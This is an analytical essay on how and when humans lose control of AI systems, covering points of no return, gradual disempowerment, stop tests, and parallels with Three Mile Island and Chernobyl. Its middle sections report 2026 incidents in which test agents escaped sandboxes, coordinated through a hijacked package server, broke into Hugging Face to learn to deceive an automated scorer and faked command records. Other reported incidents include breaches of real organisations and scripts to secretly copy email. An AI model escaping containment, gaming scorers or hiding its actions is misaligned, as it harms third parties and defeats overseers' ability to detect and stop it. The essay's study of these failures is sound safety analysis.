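In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) applied the idea of a point of no return to AI. He was writing about career planning, where a plan that takes many years to have an effect is useless if the outcome is decided sooner. He argued that the date that matters is when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That could happen years before AI systems take political control of the world, and perhaps even before anyone has put a superhuman general AI into use.

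He gives three examples. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In the second, many weaker systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

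In support, Kokotajlo cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares such risks to climate change. The effects of emissions arrive late, so Ord recommends focusing on when people can still act rather than when the disaster happens.

None of the three examples requires a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough not to. They also differ from the braking car in that a rescue is physically possible in all of them. The catastrophe in the first example would not happen if every company with a dangerous system kept it isolated. It is inevitable only for people who cannot make those companies agree to do this.

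So a claim that the point of no return has passed is incomplete unless it specifies whose actions count. In Kokotajlo's first example, the AI safety researchers may be unable to do anything useful while the heads of five companies, acting together, still can. Chin and colleagues similarly consider control in general to be relative to who holds it and at what level.

### The state of vulnerability

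Suppose the driver is travelling through fog at 30 metres per second on an empty road and can see 80 metres ahead. She can slow down at any time, and at 27 metres per second she could stop within the distance she can see, so she hasn't passed a point of no return. But while she keeps her speed, her safety depends on nothing standing in the road.

Stix and colleagues call the equivalent for AI a "state of vulnerability". A system in this state is capable enough to cause a loss of control and has, or could obtain for itself, the resources, access and permissions it would need. Only a trigger is missing, which they compare to sitting on a powder keg. People can create this state by granting wide permissions under competitive pressure, and a system can create it by exploiting a security flaw to gain resources.

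The trigger is a malfunction, which may or may not involve misalignment. One example of a malfunction without misalignment comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. When users asked about the rare string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a model explained the word "distribute" instead. The error was harmless in a chat, but nobody had foreseen it.

Stix and colleagues argue that a vulnerable society stays safe only if no trigger occurs for as long as a system is in use, and that nobody can prove in advance that none will. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice" and expect that a loss of control would eventually follow. If the chance of a trigger were 1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one trigger would reach 50% after 69 years. With a hundred such systems that failed independently, the chance would be 63% in the first year.

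This argument depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. Companies also retire old systems. Stix and colleagues base their conclusion on a map of possible pathways, most of which end in a loss of control, but the number of pathways does not show how likely each one is. They make a good case that nobody could guarantee safety, but a weaker case that disaster would be inevitable.

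Stix and colleagues' term "suspended" loss of control is also ambiguous. It covers a system that stays safe for as long as its safeguards hold it back, as well as one that is accumulating resources, will cause a disaster later and may already be past the point of no return. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that people might not know why nothing had happened yet. They recommend avoiding the state of vulnerability altogether and, if that fails, using testing, monitoring and emergency plans to try to keep the loss of control suspended indefinitely.

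### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow way of losing control that requires no triggering event and no AI that disobeys. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems need human work and cooperation. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of output.

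If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue as an existing parallel. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but machines that replaced them might not.

The longer people depend on an AI system, the harder it becomes to stop using it. When people expect AI to take over a task, they stop learning it and companies stop teaching it, even before the automation is complete. A wholesaler that regretted using an AI ordering agent after one year could hire two experienced clerks to replace it. After fifteen years, there might be no experienced clerks to hire, suppliers might accept orders only from machines, and competitors' prices might be too low for the wholesaler to afford the extra wages.

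Attempts to limit the damage can increase dependence. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could afford what they need, but the state would gain economic power over citizens whose work and taxes it no longer required.

Visible harm may come late in this process. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for some time as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete. They also describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. A minister who watched only wages and growth would see them improve during the years when the process was easiest to reverse.

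The delay also weakens the incentive to act. Massiani and colleagues weight a failure at time *T* by e^(−T/τ), where a small τ means that the decision-maker cares mostly about the near future. If τ is five years, a failure 25 years away has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. They prove that a large enough penalty for failure still makes the best controller avoid it wherever possible. In the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe, however, competition discourages caution, because a company that insists on strict human oversight may go out of business.

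The slow route may also end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. The point of no return might then come long before that event, while each disruption still looks manageable.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness, because mass unemployment could cause unrest or a fall in demand that halted investment in AI while people could still change course. Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe that intervention is currently possible, and they treat the location of any tipping point as an open research question. Their work explains how a society could pass such a point but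 does not show that any society is close to one.

### Could people switch off the data centres?

One objection to the idea that control could be lost permanently is that people can cut the power to the computers an AI system runs on. This objection is strong against scenarios in which a system keeps copying itself to new machines. A large model needs specialised chips, most of which are in a limited number of data centres, so it probably could not keep doubling across home computers as a small program can. Anyone who claims that a system is physically unstoppable should explain where it would run.

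But an off switch helps only if somebody knows which machines to switch off, has authority over them and acts in time. In Kokotajlo's first example, the company could easily switch off its own system, but its competitors would keep running theirs. In the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a general shutdown might stop the payments and food deliveries that people depend on, so a government might be unwilling to order one even though it would be technically possible.

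Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish between a government that is unwilling to regain control and one that cannot. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", which could mean that nothing would restore it or that restoring it would require too great a sacrifice. The sacrifices people will accept also change. In 2020, governments closed schools and businesses, which few people would have accepted a month earlier. The political opposition that blocks action in Kokotajlo's second example might likewise disappear within days of a serious accident.

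One can meet this objection by specifying how much people would give up to regain control. In the doubling example, a government willing to do what it takes to handle 1,000 copies has 40 hours, and one willing to do what it takes to handle 10,000 has 60. The point of no return depends on how much people would give up, and only an outcome such as human extinction is irreversible no matter what they would give up. People may accept greater sacrifices after a disaster, but the sacrifices needed to regain control may grow faster.

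### Locating the point in advance

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can tell beforehand where the point of no return lies. Massiani and colleagues and *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) both acknowledge that the viability kernel is difficult to compute even when the system's equations are known. No one has equations for a society that is adopting AI, and Stix and colleagues accept that they do not know when the threshold to the state of vulnerability they describe will be crossed.

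A driver, however, does not need to know her exact stopping distance if she leaves a generous gap. Similarly, *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) shows mathematically that a set of permitted actions smaller than the largest safe one can still guarantee safety, provided that every permitted action leads to a state in which another permitted action is available. The guarantee requires a reliable model of what each action does. Engineers might be able to provide one for an AI agent with few permissions in a well-understood setting, but almost certainly not for an entire economy.

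A wide safety margin also excludes many uses of AI that would have been harmless. Uncertainty about the boundary makes some warnings impossible to check. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, that a gradual loss of control may have begun years ago and may still be continuing. No evidence could show that he is wrong unless someone specifies what people can no longer do.

A testable claim would specify who must act, what they must do, how long it may take and how much it may cost. For instance, the wholesaler might claim that its staff could take over all ordering within two days for no more than £20,000. It could check this by switching the agent off for two days every few months and recording how many orders left on time. If each trial took longer and cost more than the last, the manager would have evidence, while she could still hire and train people, that reversal was becoming harder.

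## When people realise that control has been lost

The warehouse manager learned of her agent's nine hundred mistaken orders on Monday, more than two days after it began sending them. This gap is a recognition delay, the time between the loss of control and when the people responsible find out. The firm's directors might not find out until Wednesday, and the authorities might never find out.

The same is true of larger incidents. The people who operate a system, the leaders of their organisation, the government and the public learn at different times, and the news can get lost at each step. There may be no signal, because nobody measures what has gone wrong. People may misread a signal, as operators did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. They may understand it but not believe it matters, or they may fail to tell anyone who could act on it. All four failures probably occurred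 in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an unreleased research model. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests so it could measure the models' full abilities. Tens of thousands of agents worked in sandboxes, which are test environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from each other.

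Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an internal server meant only to supply software packages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

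According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents reached the public internet shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July. Two days later they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. The attack began early on Saturday 11 July. Once an agent could run commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of connected computers.

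OpenAI did nothing to end the attack, because it did not know about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues think that an unexpected external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face had been slow to notice too, though by days rather than weeks. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

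### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had its first warning around 26 May. Agents in a training run had exploited a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, and an internal team saw both the forbidden access and the messages agents were leaving each other.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before.

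The agents then generated so much traffic that the server failed on 4 July. Engineers investigated, found that it had been compromised, took it offline and rebuilt it with the known flaw blocked. But the leaders of the incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance, nearly six weeks after an internal team had first seen agents using it. They had closed one route out of the sandbox without asking why the agents kept looking for one. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the internet again.

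Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It also claims that the monitoring it now uses, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved this monitoring after it knew what to look for, so the claim, even if true, is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar kind of failure.

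### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out an entire intrusion. The company had reported it to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own package server, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the intruder in its systems had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI understood that the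 two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Anyone who read Hugging Face's announcement knew about the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. The police had also heard about a crime by an unknown intruder, but not that an AI developer had lost control of its agents.

How long OpenAI took to recognise that it had lost control depends on when the loss began. It took nine days if the loss began with the breach on 11 July, twelve if it began when agents reached the internet on 8 July, and 55 if it began with the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May, although some employees had seen part of the problem from the start.

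### What the agents were trying to do

Early accounts described the attack as cheating in an exam. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive an automated scorer that they expected to check their work. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that were supposed to prove success. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they had not earned.

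The assumption was wrong. OpenAI's scorer did not read these records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes on the first day.

The investigators took 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, classify the reasons the agents gave in their written reasoning. Ninety-seven mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or the records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the model's classifications closely.

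There is no evidence of hostility towards Hugging Face or towards people in general. But the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined it anyway. It also matters whether they were trying to steal an answer or learn to deceive a scorer, because the second would undermine how people check any result, not just one test.

The investigation lasted only six days. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact unpublished information, but did not pay for the work. Wijk and colleagues say nothing important to their conclusions was removed without a note.

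### Did agents take over part of OpenAI?

Stuart Russell, whose definition of loss of control appeared earlier, made a stronger claim in November 2026. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that the agents that broke into Hugging Face "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well".

Agents took over some of OpenAI's computers. On 13 July, agents from the same group that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator control of the package server. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Engineers had to rebuild the cluster.

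However, OpenAI attributes the takeover of the cluster to a different unreleased model in a separate test. That model's agents used key material left behind by the earlier activity, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not return. The phrase "a large part of OpenAI" also overstates the evidence, because the company describes damage to its research infrastructure and says customer data and products were unaffected. This is OpenAI's own account, and Wijk and colleagues were not asked to examine that part of the incident.

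### Delays in other incidents

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July and noticed it sooner. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. According to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to get it approved, but a human maintainer refused. When the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, it stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm outside the test.

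Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had mistakenly connected models under test to the internet. One model downloaded user data and deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the earliest of the tests in the first disclosure to April. If staff believed that a test was offline, they had little reason to look for damage on the internet.

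The delay can also be long outside a security test. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. The people responsible knew of it in August, but the government did not learn of it until 10 September, twelve weeks after the access.

More cases have come out since October. On 9 October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach protected data. Some of the cases it described happened in ordinary use, with minimal effect. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections.

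| Incident (2026) | Began | People responsible knew | Recognition delay | Others knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face by 13 July; public on 16 July, and on 21 July of OpenAI's role |
| Takeover of OpenAI's research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | Hours | Public in August |
| Access to Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | US government on 10 September |
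| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | 25 July at the earliest | 28 July | Up to 3 days | Public in August |
| Anthropic's first three test breaches | April at the earliest | 30 July at the latest | Up to 4 months | Public on 30 July |
| OpenAI agent's email scripts | A few weeks before 18 November | 18 November at the latest | A few weeks at most | Public on 18 November |

The table can include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed and disclosed, so it probably understates how long such delays usually last.

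### The treacherous turn

Most of these delays had ordinary causes, such as a misjudged alarm or a wrong setting. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a situation he called the treacherous turn, in which the system itself keeps people from finding out until it is too late. If a system's goals conflict with those of its developers and it can predict their reactions, it has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. It would act on its own goals only when they could no longer stop it.

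In Bostrom's scenario, years of experience suggest that more intelligent systems are safer. Self-driving cars, for instance, crash less often as their software improves. Developers give each new system more freedom because the previous one behaved well. The pattern holds until a system is capable enough to behave well for strategic reasons.

Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of safety. Suppose that inspectors see a 10% chance that a system is only pretending to cooperate. A pretender passes all of 20 tests, while an honest system has a 95% chance of passing each one and so a 36% chance of passing them all. If the system passes all 20, the probability that it is pretending rises to

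0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36) ≈ 24%

With these invented numbers, a perfect record should make the inspectors more suspicious.

The opposing view, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has called the "sordid stumble", is that a system with bad goals will give itself away before it can deceive people well. To deceive them for years, it would need to know when they were watching and what they were looking for, and never make a mistake. These abilities would probably develop gradually, so the first attempts at deception would be clumsy. Developers also run thousands of copies of a model, and a mistake by one copy could expose the others.

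The incidents of 2026 fit this second view much better. The agents in the OpenAI test discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning, and they generated so much traffic that they crashed the server they depended on. Some agents did hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples they found were small experiments, aimed at the automated scorer rather than at human investigators.

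That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a successful deception would not appear on any list of incidents, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that they missed subtler fakes. The July attack also shows that a clumsy attempt can leave plenty of evidence and still go unrecognised. Hugging Face's logs contained the stolen credentials all along, but a simple search found only a quarter of them because the agents had encoded the rest. Even if the opposing view is right, such evidence protects people only if they look at it and act on it.

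Correcting visible failures could also make later ones harder to see. If a developer retrains a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may stop cheating or may cheat only in ways the monitor misses, and the monitor's reports would look the same in both cases.

### Whether this was loss of control

Russell calls the July incident a significant loss of control, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to slow down, sees it as a warning shot. Others regard it as bad security that OpenAI has described in dramatic terms. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said that even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a person gives it an objective. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru accused the industry of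 turning its bad practices into marketing. In an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, the computer scientist John Thickstun said that OpenAI's investors read stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones.

The critics are right that people made the decisive mistakes. OpenAI chose to run the test without its usual safeguards, and its staff let the agents continue after the alarm in June. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asks why the authorities have not charged the company under US computer crime law. But OpenAI still lost control of the agents, even if it is responsible for the poor security that allowed this to happen.

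It is harder to decide which kind of control OpenAI lost. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control requires that there be no clear path to regaining it. The incident did not meet that definition, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test at any time between 8 and 13 July. It clearly met the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition, because the agents disobeyed their instructions and subverted the sandbox. In terms of the control loop, OpenAI could still intervene, but the sensing had failed.

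Counts of incidents vary for the same reason. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. The Los Angeles Times reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. The centre's figure can only be right if most of the incidents were far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

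### The stop test

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* suggests that the first clear sign of lost control may be that an operation continues after the responsible person has ordered it to stop. This practical test does not depend on what the system intended. In the paper's example, the operator of a military logistics system suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through another service.

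The article's full standard adds a time limit. People must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action before it does unacceptable harm, which requires that

time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver the order + time to confirm its effect < time available

By this standard, the UK AI Security Institute kept operational control, at least once it noticed the problem. Agents exceeded their authority, but staff stopped them within an hour, and the article reports no resulting harm. OpenAI did not meet the standard in July, because detection alone took until 19 July and the agents needed less than a day to get deep into Hugging Face's systems.

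Nobody gave a stop order during the attack, so the simpler sign, an action that continues after such an order, could not appear. The events of 19 July are closer to a real test of whether agents stop when ordered to. The alarm sounded at 12:03, and staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read the stored secrets and created a new administrator account. OpenAI's timeline records no further actions by agents after 17:37, so the order seems to have worked, but it came more than five and a half hours after the alarm.

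Confirming that everything had stopped took much longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. There is no sign that this version had done anything wrong, but the company had wrongly believed for six days that the whole family was shut down. The article therefore recommends checking a stop order against independent records that the AI system cannot alter, and treating control as unverified when those records are missing.

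The test would not detect the kind of system Bostrom describes, which cooperates only while it is weak, because such a system would obey every stop order during that time. Passing the test shows that people can stop the system now, but gives little evidence about whether they could stop a more capable one.

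## Nuclear accidents as a comparison

Investigators have studied the two best-known nuclear power plant accidents far more thoroughly than any AI incident. In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misread their instruments for more than two hours while their reactor lost its cooling water. In 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, pressed the emergency stop button and the reactor's power rose. Stix and colleagues are probably right that the nuclear industry's uses of "loss of control" don't apply well to AI. But the accidents can still help with the different question of whether people could have anticipated them.

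### Delayed neutrons

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases heat and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Power stays level as long as each generation of neutrons is the same size as the last. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance. At a reactivity of 0.001, every 1,000 neutrons in one generation produce about 1,001 in the next.

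Most neutrons from fission are prompt, meaning they appear the moment the nucleus splits. In uranium-235, about 0.65% come later, when fragments of the nucleus decay. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, sorts the delayed neutrons into six groups with half-lives between 0.23 and 55.7 seconds. Another part of the handbook, *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, puts the average delay at 12.5 seconds and explains that nobody could control a reactor without this delay.

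Suppose that prompt neutrons alone set the pace and that one generation takes 0.0001 seconds. Power would then follow

P(t) = P₀ · e^(ρt/ℓ)

where P₀ is the power at the start, ρ the reactivity and ℓ the time per generation. At a reactivity of 0.001, power would grow e-fold, or about 2.7 times, every tenth of a second, and about 22,000-fold in one second. BYU's *Lecture 19 notes*, from Brigham Young University, give this figure and also a milder one, 117-fold, for a generation time of 0.00021 seconds. Either would be far too fast to control.

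The delayed neutrons, 0.65% of the total, take about 12.8 seconds to appear, which adds about 0.083 seconds to the average generation time and makes it roughly 800 times as long. Using this simple method, BYU calculates that power takes 83 seconds to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) and rises by only 1.2% in the first second.

A more exact method treats the six groups separately. A training manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, relates reactivity to the time *T* in which power grows e-fold. One can write the equation as

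ρ = ℓ/T + Σ βᵢ/(1 + λᵢT)

Here βᵢ is the share of neutrons in group *i*, and λᵢ is the group's decay rate, which equals 0.693 divided by its half-life. With the handbook's figures for uranium-235, the equation gives 55 seconds at a reactivity of 0.001. The table extends the calculation to higher reactivities. It assumes a generation time of 0.0001 seconds, a constant reactivity and a core that behaves as a single unit. In a real reactor, the rising heat would change the reactivity.

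| Reactivity | Time for power to grow e-fold |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55 seconds |
| 0.003 | 7 seconds |
| 0.005 | 1.3 seconds |
| 0.0065 | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.0075 | 0.08 seconds |

A fivefold increase in reactivity, from 0.001 to 0.005, shortens the time more than fortyfold. At about 0.0065, the reactivity equals the share of delayed neutrons, and prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction, a state engineers call prompt critical. The IAEA manual warns against reaching it by accident, although some research reactors with specially designed fuel reach it on purpose for a brief pulse.

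The emergency rods at Chernobyl took 18 seconds to enter the core fully. If power is growing by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 55 seconds, it rises by about 40% in those 18 seconds, which a reactor can survive. Once that 55-second interval shrinks to about a second, neither the operators nor the rods can respond in time.

### Three Mile Island

The chain reaction at Three Mile Island stopped automatically within seconds, so the accident was not a runaway reaction. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are still decaying, and it needs cooling water for a long time afterwards.

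The accident at Three Mile Island began at 4:00 in the morning on 28 March 1979. A relief valve on the cooling system opened to let out excess pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that a lamp in the control room had misled the operators. The lamp showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and they disregarded other signs that it was still open.

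The operators then made the leak worse by cutting back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were forcing water into the reactor. They reduced the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because the water level was high in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they had been trained to worry about filling the system completely. The gauge showed the tank's level correctly, but the reactor was still losing water. More than a third of the cooling system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes.

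The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, but the operators never lost the ability to intervene. They could have stopped the leak at any point by closing a backup valve, and the commission concluded that even with the first valve open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone. As with OpenAI in July 2026, the sensing part of the control loop had failed, but at Three Mile Island the people in charge knew from the start that something was wrong. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The panel displayed pressure and temperature but did not directly indicate that together they meant the water was boiling.

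The President's Commission records that the plant installed the misleading lamp after the same valve had stuck open about a year earlier. That failure had shown that operators needed to know the valve's position, but the lamp could not indicate it.

The accident destroyed much of the core and cost at least $1 billion. Between 2.4 and 13 million curies of noble gases, which hardly react with other substances, escaped. Radioactive iodine was the greatest concern during the accident, but at most 17 curies of it got out, while 7.5 million remained in the main cooling circuit alone. The commission cites an estimate of 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the two million people who lived within 50 miles. It considers severe but short-lived mental stress the most serious effect on health.

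### Chernobyl

On the night of 25 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The regional grid controller had asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor had spent much of the day at about half power. At 00:28 its heat output fell unexpectedly from about 500 megawatts to 30 or less. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the fuel, so the operators had to withdraw control rods, which also absorb neutrons, to raise the power again. They reached only 200 megawatts, well below the planned 700, and decided to run the test anyway.

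In this state the reactor was unstable. Its cooling water absorbed neutrons, so when some of the water turned to steam, more neutrons survived to split nuclei, which produced more heat and more steam. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisers, reports that losing all the water could add reactivity equal to four to five times the delayed-neutron share, far more than prompt neutrons alone need to sustain the reaction. The designers had calculated that such a loss would shut the reactor down.

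The operators could see little of this. At such low power they relied mainly on detectors outside the core, all at mid-height, which could not show that the top and bottom halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. A computer some 50 metres from the control desk calculated the reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods still effectively in the core, but each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes. The rules required a margin of at least 15 rods, and a calculation after the accident put it at eight.

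The test began at 01:23:04, and for about half a minute no one needed to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency stop button, for reasons investigators never established.

Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs neutrons better than graphite does, so reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing part arrived. Nearly all the rods had been raised, so this happened with many of them at once. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, the excessive-power alarms went off. Later calculations suggest that power rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds, and the fuel broke up and destroyed the reactor.

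The IAEA's advisers say nobody knows for certain what started the surge, because the slowing pumps probably increased the steam as well. They call the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, whose findings they reprint, concluded that pressing the emergency stop button initiated the accident. It also concluded that using the button at any time after about 00:30 would probably have damaged the core.

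If this is right, the emergency stop had ceased to be a safe way to shut down the reactor 53 minutes before anyone pressed it, while the reactor still appeared to be under control. An operator who believed during that time that he could always fall back on the button would have been wrong. This was not necessarily the point of no return, because a different sequence of actions might still have saved the reactor.

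A reliable account took years to emerge. In August 1986 Soviet experts told the IAEA that the accident had resulted from an improbable series of violations by the staff, and its advisers found this plausible. But some of the supposed violations had broken no rule; for example, nothing had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The experts also did not mention the defect in the rods, which Soviet officials first acknowledged in 1987.

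### The warnings

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes the Davis-Besse failure to a missing relay in the valve's control circuit. The water level in the pressurizer rose while pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The event had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. It was a precursor, a milder event that shares part of the causal chain of a later accident.

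Several people recognised the danger. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. He proposed two simple conditions for operators to check before stopping the emergency pumps. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to stop the pumps too early, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the same combination of rising water level and falling pressure. According to the President's Commission, neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC passed clear instructions on to the plants before the accident, which happened 13 months after the memorandum.

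The warning about Chernobyl came in late 1983, when engineers starting up the Ignalina plant in Lithuania measured the rise in reactivity as control rods began to descend. They found the same effect when starting up Chernobyl's fourth reactor, the one that later exploded. The scientific organisation responsible for the design warned that a fuller analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". Engineers proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many the operators could withdraw completely. The chief designer told the other plants that restrictions would follow, but they never did, and the IAEA's advisers write that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

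A government commission had already recommended a faster emergency system after a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad. Officials blamed that accident on a manufacturing defect, and the staff at Chernobyl did not learn the real causes. Less than a month and a half after the 1986 accident, the authorities announced the main improvements, including keeping the rods partly inserted. Engineers later installed an emergency system that worked in 2.5 seconds. Money or technical difficulty may have delayed the new system, but neither explains why nobody had limited the withdrawal of the rods before the accident.

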